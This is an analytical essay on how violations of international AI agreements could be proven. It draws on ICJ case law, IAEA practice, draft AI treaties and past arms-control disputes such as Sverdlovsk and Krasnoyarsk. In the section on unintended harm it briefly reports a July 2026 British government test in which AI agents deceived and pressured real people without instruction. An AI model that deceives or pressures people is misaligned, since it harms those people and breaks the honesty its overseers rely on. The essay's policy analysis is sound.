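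The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, dealt with hidden evidence in its first case. In October 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines. In its 1949 judgment, the court held that Albania's control of its waters did not in itself prove that it knew about the mines, or shift the burden of proof. But a victim often can't collect direct evidence on another state's territory, so the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

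Albania had watched the strait closely, and experts concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court therefore found that Albania must have known about the mines and was responsible for failing to warn ships. It did not accept the more serious allegation that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help, because Britain had not proved it. By the same reasoning, a government that keeps inspectors out of a data center could not insist on direct evidence, but its control of the site alone would not prove a violation.

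The court was more demanding in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It required fully conclusive evidence that the crimes had happened and that Serbia was responsible for them. It found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had failed to prevent it. Serbia had supplied Yugoslav defense council records with parts blacked out, and Bosnia had asked the court to demand the full versions. The court declined, and its vice-president argued in dissent that it should have required the records or drawn inferences from their absence. An accuser in an AI case therefore can't count on a court to hold missing records against a government.

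The lower standard of "reasonable grounds" comes from the Investigation and Identification Team of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which identifies those behind chemical attacks in Syria. UN fact-finding commissions often use the same wording. The standard requires less proof than a criminal conviction, which suits a team that can name a perpetrator but can't punish anyone or make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty.

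Under the usual safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency's board can act when inspectors can't verify that no nuclear material has gone missing, even without proof that any has. A state therefore can't escape consequences just by blocking inspectors. The agency's statute separately provides for reporting "non-compliance" to the UN Security Council, but doesn't define how much proof the board needs.

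Copying the "unable to verify" standard into an AI treaty would be risky because estimates of a site's total computing are never exact. Every honest operator could fail unless the treaty set a margin of error. The standard would work better for specific duties that an honest operator can always meet, such as admitting inspectors or keeping logs.

The United States publishes judgments of other countries' compliance, and the wording shows how confident it is. In a 1984 report, it called a Soviet radar "almost certainly" a violation, some nuclear tests a "likely" violation, and activity at a missile site a "probable" violation. American intelligence agencies now use "likely" and "probable" interchangeably for a chance of 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" for 95% to 99%. If compliance reports used the same scale, a "likely" violation on the illustrative ladder would justify an inspection but not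 the use of force.

Export control shows how one government can use several standards of proof for the same conduct. In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, Alperovitch (2026), who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, urged Congress to make more use of civil penalties against chip smuggling, because criminal prosecution is slow and needs more proof. He notes that a company that prosecutors can't convict could still face large fines, lose its export privileges or government contracts, and be publicly named as a violator. The decision rule supports requiring less proof for fines, since a wrongful fine does less harm than a wrongful prison sentence. But a company that can't export may go bankrupt, so a permanent export ban should require stronger evidence than a modest fine, even though both are civil penalties.

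### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

Proving that a private company trained an oversized model is not enough to prove that its government broke a promise. The usual rules on state responsibility come from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its army, ministries and intelligence agencies, even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for a private company's conduct mainly if it gave the company legal authority to act on its behalf, if it instructed, directed or controlled the conduct, or if it later adopted the conduct as its own.

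The International Court of Justice interprets control narrowly. In 1986 it held that the United States was not responsible for all the abuses of the Nicaraguan contra rebels, although it had financed, trained and armed them. In the Bosnian case it confirmed that a state is responsible for such a group's actions only if it gave instructions for the specific operation or had effective control over it. A company's training run would therefore be an act of the government if a ministry ordered that particular run, but not merely because the state subsidised the company or even fully owned it.

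Such orders are hard to find, but a treaty can remove the need to prove them by requiring each government to prevent violations on its territory. The government would then be responsible for its own failure, as Albania was for not warning ships and Serbia was for not preventing genocide. In the earlier blackout example, the full accusation against the rival government had only a 46% chance of being true. If the group clearly operated from the rival's territory and the treaty made governments answerable for any such attack, investigators would not have to prove the order, and the chance that the accusation was true would rise to 76%.

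The disadvantage is that a government could be in breach because a company deceived it. It would be fairer to require such a government to stop the violation and punish the company, and to reserve heavier sanctions for governments that ordered or knowingly tolerated a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest a way to tell these cases apart. Cloud providers and host governments can reasonably be expected to detect violations on their own computers or territory sooner than international inspectors can, so a treaty could require them to report what they find. Prompt reporting would be some evidence of a government's good faith.

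### If nobody intended the harm

AI also makes intent harder to prove, because a system may do damage that nobody planned. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, and most legal writers think a state breaks this rule only if it meant to use force. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026), a professor of international law, argues instead that a state can break the rule without intention or negligence, as long as its conduct caused the harm.

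On this account, causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct and that a reasonable state in the same position could have foreseen it. If a government sends an AI-controlled surveillance drone over a neighbor's territory and the drone crashes in a storm and kills people, the government is responsible if forecasters had predicted the storm, but not if it was a freak storm. If someone hacks the drone and makes it attack, the government is responsible only if it should have expected such interference.

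Buchan considers almost all the harm foreseeable when a state releases a poorly tested system, so a government could not use its own ignorance as a defense. This matters especially for systems that do things their developers never enabled them to do, which Buchan treats mainly as a future problem. But in the British government's July 2026 test, AI agents already deceived and pressured real people without being instructed to. A government that releases similar agents now would find it hard to call such behavior unforeseeable.

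This view has limited legal support. Australia and New Zealand refer to the "intended or reasonably expected" effects of cyber operations, and the African Union uses similar language. Buchan's main historical example is more ambiguous. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of an outdated map, China called it a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", but did not explicitly invoke the ban on the use of force.

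If courts accepted Buchan's view, investigators would need records of how officials had tested the system and what earlier failures they knew about, instead of proof of what the officials wanted. The accused state would hold most of those records. Investigators would still need to prove that the state had deployed the system, which is a separate question from causation. Even a proven breach would not automatically allow the victim to strike back, because the right of self-defense applies only to an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice treats as a graver use of force.

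An AI treaty's drafters can decide separately for each red line whether a violation must be intentional, so they don't have to adopt either side's view. For a limit on training runs, exceeding the permitted number of operations could count as a violation whether or not it was intentional. Intention could still affect the penalty.

### Who should decide?

At present, each government judges other states' compliance for itself. This is quick, and it lets the government use secret intelligence without revealing it. But a government may believe what suits it, and its rivals have little reason to trust its verdict. A more independent system looks unlikely soon. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that at the UN Security Council in 2026, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralized international control of AI.

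A technical secretariat, the permanent expert staff of a treaty body, would be better placed to judge evidence consistently, but only if governments gave it access. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, notes that the OPCW has 193 member states and great expertise but can't compel an AI company to disclose its safety tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would give experts much more power. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of large models and could pause their development if the risks were unacceptable, even without proof of a violation. A lower evidence standard is reasonable for a short pause because it is fairly easy to reverse, though a company could lose its lead during a pause of several months.

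Political councils can authorize responses that experts can't, such as sanctions. The 35 governments on the IAEA's board vote on whether a state has failed to comply, and their votes may reflect alliances as well as evidence. At the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members, which include the two leading AI powers, can veto sanctions.

Courts are more independent but slow, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The Corfu Channel judgment came two and a half years after the explosions, and Bosnia waited almost 14 years for its judgment, whereas a prohibited training run might take 29 days. The court can order temporary measures within weeks, but a final judgment would be more useful for compensation or for clearing an innocent state's name than for stopping the run.

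The decision rule suggests a way to divide the work. The chance of a violation is mainly a technical question, so a secretariat could estimate it and publish its reasoning. How harmful a mistake would be is mainly a political question, so a council could set the thresholds in advance and choose the response. A court could review the decision afterward. Politics would still play a part, but governments would find it harder to present reluctance to act as doubt about the facts, or eagerness to act as certainty.

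### Showing secret intelligence to skeptics

The best evidence may come from an informant inside the suspected project or from an intercepted call. A government that publishes this evidence could get the informant killed or lose access to the calls. If it keeps the evidence secret and only announces that it is sure, skeptics learn little, because a government that was mistaken or lying would probably say the same.

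Sometimes the government can safely reveal its evidence. In 1962, the American ambassador showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. A photograph of a data center would be less persuasive because it wouldn't show a training run. Many governments will also want more than a confident presentation, because much of what Colin Powell told the council about Iraq's weapons in 2003 was wrong.

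A safer method is to use secret intelligence to decide where to look, then rely on what inspectors find. If an informant reported undeclared chips in a certain hall, inspectors could visit it and publish the chips' serial numbers without revealing why they chose that hall. The IAEA has used intelligence from member states in this way, including in North Korea. The accuser could also give the secretariat a sealed prediction of what the inspectors will find. An accurate, specific prediction would be good evidence that the source was reliable.

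When inspection is impossible, the accuser could show the evidence to a few trusted experts from several countries. The experts could check whether the reports came from independent sources, which would have exposed the heavy reliance on the informant Curveball before the Iraq war. But intelligence services usually forbid recipients to share their information without permission, so some council members might have to vote on evidence they had never seen.

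In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to hand over certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it. A government can therefore sometimes withhold secrets from a court without being penalized, but it can't expect judges to rely on evidence they haven't seen.

### What draft AI agreements say about proof

Researchers have written much more about how to detect violations than about how to declare them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for example, leaves collective decisions and enforcement out of its scope. The most detailed draft provisions on proof are in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence that MIRI published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would create an agency with a 15-member Executive Council, made up of the five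 permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states.

| Step | Evidence required | Who decides | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a concern | None specified | Any member state | Reply within 36 hours, clarification within 5 days |
| Challenge inspection | "Credible information" | Majority of the council | Access within 24 hours |
| Finding of a violation | None specified | Majority of the council | No deadline |
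| Sabotage or military force | "Credible evidence" | Any member state | Council reviews it afterward |

The early steps fit the ladder well, because asking a question requires no proof and an inspection requires only a credible reason. But the draft describes the proof needed for an inspection and for an attack in almost the same words. It does require that an attack be necessary and proportionate, and that force come only after sanctions and other measures, except in emergencies. A state that attacks must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but not its evidence.

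Another provision lowers the burden of proof further by letting other states assume that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorization is aiming for superintelligence. The reason is that it would be almost impossible to prove what a secret project hoped to build. But the same assumption would apply to a company that exceeded a limit through an accounting error, and only the requirements of necessity and proportionality would protect it from attack.

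MIRI's drafters argue that explicit permission to use force would strengthen deterrence. They chose short deadlines, hoping states would wait for the council's ruling before acting. The clarification period and inspection notice take about six days in total, plus the time for the council to vote. Inspectors could therefore arrive well before the end of a 29-day training run if it were discovered near its start. Drafters could keep the permission but require evidence close to the International Court of Justice's "fully conclusive" standard, with an exception when a state refuses inspectors and delay would be disastrous.

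If Anyone Builds It's draft requires at least eight of the 15 council members to vote for an inspection, so cautious governments can block one by abstaining. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The convention's version fits the decision rule better, because an unnecessary inspection usually does much less harm than a missed violation. The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in each country would already reduce the risk of harassment.

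Scher and colleagues propose a council that would initially have only two members, the United States and China. Each country would use its own intelligence services to satisfy itself that the other was complying. If the council decided by majority vote, it could not find either member in violation without that member's consent. In practice, each would still judge the other, though the agreement would give them better information and a place to argue about it.

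The same proposal shows how careful drafting can make a violation easier to prove. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and also bans groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Running at 40% of peak performance, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Inspectors who found 1,000 undeclared H100s would have proved a violation without knowing what the chips had computed.

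*From Particles to Policy* (2026) suggests a similar approach for agreements on cooling the planet by releasing particles into the upper atmosphere. A country that blamed a drought on another's particles would have to show that the other country had exceeded its measured limit. If the other country had stayed within its limit, the claim would fail even if the drought was real. This would make invented accusations harder to sustain, but a state could do real harm while obeying the limit. An AI treaty with only a compute limit would have the same weakness.

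Other proposals rely more on auditors. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that constraints on the development and deployment of frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. An audit can make the facts much clearer, but someone still has to decide whether an unexplained result is a violation. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an advocacy essay drafted with AI tools, criticizes the *AI 2040* plan on this point, because officials would have to judge whether a discrepancy in the chip count was an accounting error or part of a covert project. The essay proposes a code of conduct that commits officials to honesty. A written evidence standard would be easier to enforce, because other governments could compare the officials' decision with the published evidence.

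## How were ambiguous arms-control violations handled in the past?

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article called "After Detection—What?" Most of the debate on arms control was then about how to detect violations. Iklé argued that detection deters a violator only if it expects a costly response, a case he had already made in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960). A simple formula shows the idea, assuming that the violator keeps its gain even if caught:

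expected result of cheating = gain − chance of detection × chance of a response × cost of the response

Suppose a violator gains 1 from cheating and would lose 3 if the victims responded. If inspectors catch 95% of violations but the victims respond to only 30% of those, the violator still gains about 0.15 on average (1 − 0.95 × 0.3 × 3). If inspectors catch only half but the victims respond to 80% of those, the violator loses 0.2 on average.

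Iklé doubted that governments injured by a violation would respond reliably, for reasons that Roberts (2001) summarizes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. The world public soon forgets a violation, and the injured government may have other policies it doesn't want to endanger. That government could build the weapons it had given up under the agreement, but this only restores the earlier balance. The violator can then think "heads you lose, tails we're even". Iklé therefore wanted the injured side to go further and show that it would spend more on defense and risk an arms race. This threat is expensive to carry out, so a violator has some reason to doubt it.

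Roberts adds that states rarely act against cheating that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. Some governments also find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to help punish the violator, and ambiguous evidence makes this easier.

### Three inspections or seven

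The United States gradually reduced the number of inspections it demanded in the test-ban talks with the Soviet Union. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains that its standard demand in the early 1960s was 20 a year. This would have let inspectors visit the sites of a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The demand later fell to between eight and ten, then to seven in February 1963, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

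Moscow usually offered to allow three inspections. It withdrew that offer in late 1961, returned to two or three in December 1962, and refused any inspections in July 1963. A misunderstanding worsened the dispute. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials came away from two informal conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, held without an interpreter, believing that he had offered two to four. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the supposed offer, which Washington said it had never made.

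Allowing seven inspections instead of three would probably have helped to detect a testing program, but hardly at all to detect a single test. If inspectors chose at random among 100 tremors and one was a secret test, they would have had a 3% chance of finding it with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. If ten of the tremors were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would have risen from 27% to 53%. These figures are only a rough guide, because inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

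Besides the number of inspections, the Soviets also objected to what inspectors might learn. Khrushchev later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". President Eisenhower had hoped that inspections would open up Soviet society to outside observers. The American demand rested partly on a mistake, because new data had led Washington to overestimate how hard it was to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes.

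### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits germ weapons but allows defensive research, so whether the outbreak was evidence of a violation depended on its cause.

The West first heard of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk from a brief report in a Russian émigré newspaper that October. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepts from the spring. They found possible roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site, and concluded that the site had released anthrax spores into the air. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

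The United States was right that the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk came from a Soviet military facility, but some well-qualified people doubted it for more than a decade. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence. He noticed that most of it was secondhand, and an American professor who had been living in the city had seen nothing unusual. Because people had kept dying for nearly two months, American analysts wrongly assumed that the later victims had eaten infected meat, but Meselson found no evidence of intestinal anthrax. Scientists later rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness. In 1988, Soviet doctors came to the United States to argue that infected meat had caused the outbreak, and Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible".

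In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team visited that June. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, used a list of the dead, gravestones and interviews with families. They then narrowed down the source and the date:

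1. They mapped where 66 of the victims had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were in a strip about 4 kilometers long, running south from Compound 19.
2. Five victims lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday, 2 April.
3. Airport records showed the wind blowing along the strip that Monday. It seldom blew that way during the rest of April.
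4. Farm animals had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, one of them 50 kilometers away.

The wind records came from an American archive. Outsiders found it much harder to trace the victims' movements, because that required talking to the families.

The map proved where the spores came from but not that the site was making weapons. Meselson and colleagues estimated that a gram or less was released, an amount that defensive research could explain. American weapons specialists thought it must have been pounds. Ken Alibek, a senior defector from the Soviet program, said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and others who had worked in the program said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. Together with Yeltsin's admission, this testimony makes a strong case for a violation, though a Russian general still denied it in 1998.

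American officials pressed the accusation throughout the 1980s, but the program continued. The Soviet Union set up a new plant in Kazakhstan and developed a strain of anthrax three times as lethal. Iklé had feared that a violator would carry on like this even after the other side detected the violation.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins for use against resistance fighters in Laos and Cambodia. The first reports had come from refugees from the Hmong, an ethnic group in Laos, many of whom described aircraft dropping a yellow liquid that fell like rain. Haig said that laboratory analysis now provided physical evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the scientist asked to prepare the findings for release had protested that publishing them would be "ill advised" because nobody had confirmed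 the tests, but a State Department official overruled her.

The accused governments denied everything, and outside scientists offered a better explanation, that the yellow spots were bee droppings. Meselson and Robinson (2008) recount in *The Yellow Rain Affair* that in January 1982 a British government scientist looked at a sample under a microscope and saw mostly pollen. Laboratories eventually found that at least 100 samples were mostly pollen. American officials replied that the Soviets had added the pollen deliberately, to keep the toxins in victims' lungs. But the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf. The grains that researchers checked were hollow, as pollen is after a bee has digested it.

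In March 1984, Meselson and two bee experts watched wild honeybees in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The bees flew too high to see easily.

The evidence of toxins was also weak. Nearly all of it came from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which had handled large amounts of the same toxins and could have contaminated its samples. An American army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no toxins, and British, French and Swedish laboratories found none either. Supporters of the accusation said the toxins might have broken down before these tests.

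The refugees' stories were no more reliable. The first army interviewers had spoken only to people who said they were eyewitnesses. When a more careful team questioned one man again in 1984, he said he had only heard about attacks he had earlier claimed to have seen.

Katz and Singer dispute this conclusion in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), which reviews more than 8,000 pages of declassified documents. They think the evidence, on balance, suggests that chemical or biological weapons were used, although they don't consider it definitive. They point out that between 1979 and 1982, refugee reports matched other intelligence about battles and flights more than 60% of the time. But aircraft were attacking the Hmong, so many of the reports would have matched even if no poison had been used.

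Katz and Singer's other main argument is that bees can't explain the toxins in victims' blood and urine, but this argument depends on the disputed tests. They report that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and that all the controls, taken from people who had not been attacked, tested negative. Meselson and Robinson cite an army report in which 24 of 146 controls tested positive. The matching totals suggest that one side may have confused victims with controls, and an audit of the original records might settle it. Neither side is neutral, since Katz was a State Department consultant and Meselson had argued against the accusation for decades.

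*The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) calls it a mystery whether anyone used toxins at all. The public evidence falls far short of proving Haig's accusation, but the United States never withdrew it. According to Roberts, the affair led many American allies to conclude that Washington was confused about its own evidence. Wampler and Blanton think that, because both accusations came from the same agencies, the affair probably also strengthened Meselson's doubts about the Sverdlovsk accusation, which turned out to be true.

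Tucker thinks US officials had forgotten the lesson by August 1998, when the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Their main public evidence that the factory made a nerve-agent ingredient was a single soil sample. No laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result, and nobody had tested control samples to rule out an innocent source such as a pesticide.

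### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the Soviet Union and the United States to build new early-warning radars only along their own borders, facing outward. In July 1983 an American satellite detected one deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. It was about ten stories high and had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

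Moscow said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* explains that this was hard to believe because the radar pointed in a direction ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet missile warning but not very useful for following satellites. Anyone with a good photograph could check the direction, and in 1987 a Swedish company published a satellite image that appeared to support the American case.

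At least one Soviet official privately agreed. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a note since published by the National Security Archive that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. But the Soviet Union took almost three more years to give up the radar. It offered to turn the site into an international space center, or to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to stay in the treaty for an agreed period. It also accused the United States of violating the treaty with a new radar in Greenland.

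The United States refused these offers. In 1988 it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported. Construction stopped that October. A year later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told legislators that the station "directly and openly violated" the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). He had already promised the Americans that the Soviet Union would dismantle it completely.

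The treaty's wording made the violation easier to prove, because the United States had to show only where the radar stood and which way it faced. The United States could also withhold agreements that the Soviet Union wanted, the kind of consequence Iklé had in mind. Mikhail Gorbachev's government was trying to distance itself from its predecessors' mistakes, which probably helped, so the same pressure might not have worked on an earlier Soviet leader.

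Judging such a radar by its purpose is much harder, as a later dispute shows. Russia alleged that a radar at Vardø, in Norway, was part of an American missile defense system. American and Norwegian officials said that it only tracked space debris, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says US Radar Violates ABM Treaty*. Washington had rejected a similar explanation for the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

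### Syria's reactor at al-Kibar

American analysts had noticed a large building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria before 2007, but they couldn't tell what it was for. The builders had covered it with extra walls and a false roof, and it had no cooling towers. In spring 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside the building, which showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon.

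The American agencies were highly confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they hadn't found a plant to extract plutonium or any work on a bomb. President George W. Bush therefore declined Israel's request to bomb it and proposed diplomacy instead. Israel thought waiting was too dangerous and destroyed the building itself on 6 September 2007.

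Syria said the building had been an ordinary military site. It quickly cleared away the rubble and put up a new building in the same place. When the IAEA finally sent inspectors in June 2008, they found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency considered unlikely. Syria then refused further visits.

In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board voted by 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the UN Security Council, which took no action. The strike had ended the danger but also made the violation harder to prove, because it destroyed much of the evidence and gave Syria an excuse to remove the rest.

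### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing one, but it published few details and didn't publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. Russia at first said it didn't know which missile the United States meant. It later admitted the missile existed but said its range was 480 kilometers.

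The INF Treaty let a state test a missile beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said Russia had tested the 9M729 that way and had then fired it over shorter distances from a mobile ground launcher. Each test could look lawful, but Coats said that together they gave Russia a mobile missile that could fly a forbidden distance.

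The evidence behind Washington's accusation stayed secret. NATO governments jointly endorsed the accusation in December 2018, more than four years after Washington first made it. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher, but the United States did not attend because nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it. The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001. Russia also accused the United States of having launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles.

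The United States and Russia never agreed on the facts. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile the same month. Iklé thought this kind of restorative response was too weak to deter anyone. Russia kept the disputed missile, the 9M729. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing it at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. If they were right, the missile violated the treaty, as Washington had claimed.

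### What ended the disputes

| Dispute | Explanation offered | What settled it | Time from first sign or accusation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Contaminated meat | Yeltsin's admission, then a map of the victims | 13 years to the admission | Weapons program continued |
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Denial; outside scientists proposed bee droppings | Pollen explained the spots, but no official finding | Still open officially | American credibility suffered |
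| Krasnoyarsk, 1983 | Space tracking | Location and direction, then an admission | 6 years | Soviet Union gave up the radar |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Ordinary military building | Photographs from inside, then uranium particles | 4 years to the IAEA's conclusion | Israel bombed it; no UN penalty |
| 9M729, 2014 | Range below the limit | No agreement between the parties | 5 years to the end of the treaty | Both sides free to build such missiles |

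These five cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. They became famous because they were hard to settle, and the main accusers were the United States and its allies. Still, Krasnoyarsk was the only case in which remote sensing came close to settling the dispute, and the rule there covered things a satellite could see. At Sverdlovsk and al-Kibar, outsiders needed information from people or places that the accused government controlled.

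Both admissions came after a change of policy or regime. Yeltsin could blame a state that no longer existed, and Shevardnadze was criticizing decisions made under earlier leaders. Governments that still relied on their original explanation kept repeating it even when the evidence against it was strong, so an accuser should not count on a confession.

The accusation about Sverdlovsk was true, but independent experts disbelieved it because the public evidence was secondhand and part of the official story was wrong. Similarly, Washington's secrecy about the 9M729 missile probably made its allies slower to agree. The yellow rain accusation gained acceptance inside the American government because it seemed to have laboratory proof and officials reinterpreted the pollen to fit it. American analysts made the same kind of mistake about Iraq two decades later.

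### How well the comparison fits AI

Suppose the rival state accuses its neighbor over the unexplained building from the first section. If their agreement bans undeclared data centers above a certain size, the dispute would resemble the one over Krasnoyarsk. The accuser would only need to show that the building is an undeclared data center above that size. If the agreement instead limits the number of operations in a training run, the dispute would be more like the one over the 9M729. A photograph can't show the size of a training run, just as it can't show a missile's range, and the accused government would hold the records.

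Such delays are a worse problem for AI. Even al-Kibar took about four years from the first good evidence to an official finding, or 50 times the length of the 29-day training run in the earlier example. The Soviet Union could still give up the Krasnoyarsk radar after six years of argument, but a government that lost a similar argument about a training run could not so easily give up the model, because it might have kept hidden copies.

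The yellow rain case is a useful warning for disputes about what an AI model can do. Tucker reports that Meselson and other critics thought the investigators had failed to protect the sample from tampering, send parts of it to independent laboratories, and test suitable controls. Investigators who obtained a suspicious AI model could guard against the same failures by recording a digital fingerprint of the file, having several teams test identical copies, and running the same tests on models known to be lawful. If the lawful models also failed, the suspicious model's failure would prove little.

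People who apply nuclear history to AI often confuse different kinds of verification. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) distinguishes the IAEA's safeguards from arms control between rivals. Safeguards are meant to confirm that a country's civilian nuclear industry is not diverting material that could be used in weapons. In arms control, states check each other's compliance with negotiated limits, sometimes through intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance.

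For AI, safeguards would suit a company that says its chips only serve customers, since inspectors would check whether anyone had diverted the chips to a forbidden training run. An agreement between two governments to limit their military AI would need the other kind of check, at sites that both have strong reasons to keep secret. Safeguards alone are not enough, because the IAEA was inspecting Syria's declared nuclear material while Syria built an undeclared reactor at Al-Kibar. Panda and McKeon also argue that politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has, which fits the dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections.

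A common objection to comparing AI with arms control is that missiles and reactors are easier to define and count than anything in AI. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. The INF Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement of an AI model's code and weights shows whether it would escalate a conflict or disobey an order.

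This objection is strong against red lines on capability or behavior but weaker against limits on compute, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. In War on the Rocks, Daley uses work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to place AI compute between missile silos and biological equipment. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize. Biological equipment is much harder to judge because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A big cluster of AI chips is about as visible as a silo but can have as many innocent uses as a fermenter.

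*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) focuses on AI development that uses thousands of chips, where the comparison with nuclear arms control is strongest. Baker is fairly optimistic that, with enough preparation, verification would be no harder than problems that nuclear arms control has managed. But that preparation includes developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and these methods are not ready.

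Better algorithms also gradually undermine compute limits, a problem that missile limits did not have. A missile that could fly 500 kilometers was about as threatening in 2019 as in 1987, so the INF Treaty's range limit stayed meaningful for three decades.

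## What if the line is crossed gradually?

Suppose the owner of the unexplained building trains a model 5% above the agreed limit and blames a metering error. The next model is 10% over, and the owner says engineers had to repeat a failed step. Then the owner starts counting only the first stage of training and argues that the agreement never mentioned the rest. The rival has good evidence of all three, but none seems serious enough to justify ending the agreement.

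### Why small steps go unpunished

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between nuclear powers, described these "salami tactics" in *Arms and Influence* (1966). His example is a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no movement differs enough from the last one to justify a scolding. Soon he is swimming, and his parents are only asking him to stay in sight. Schelling thought that most commitments have a threshold, usually an unclear one, below which nobody enforces them. A state can start below it and gradually go further.

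Suppose the rival would lose 10 units from a full violation and 3 units from a confrontation, through lost trade and perhaps the end of the agreement. It would confront a violator who did everything at once. But if the violator takes ten steps that each lose the rival 1 unit, and the rival judges each step separately, confrontation always looks worse than letting the step pass, so the rival ends up losing all 10 units.

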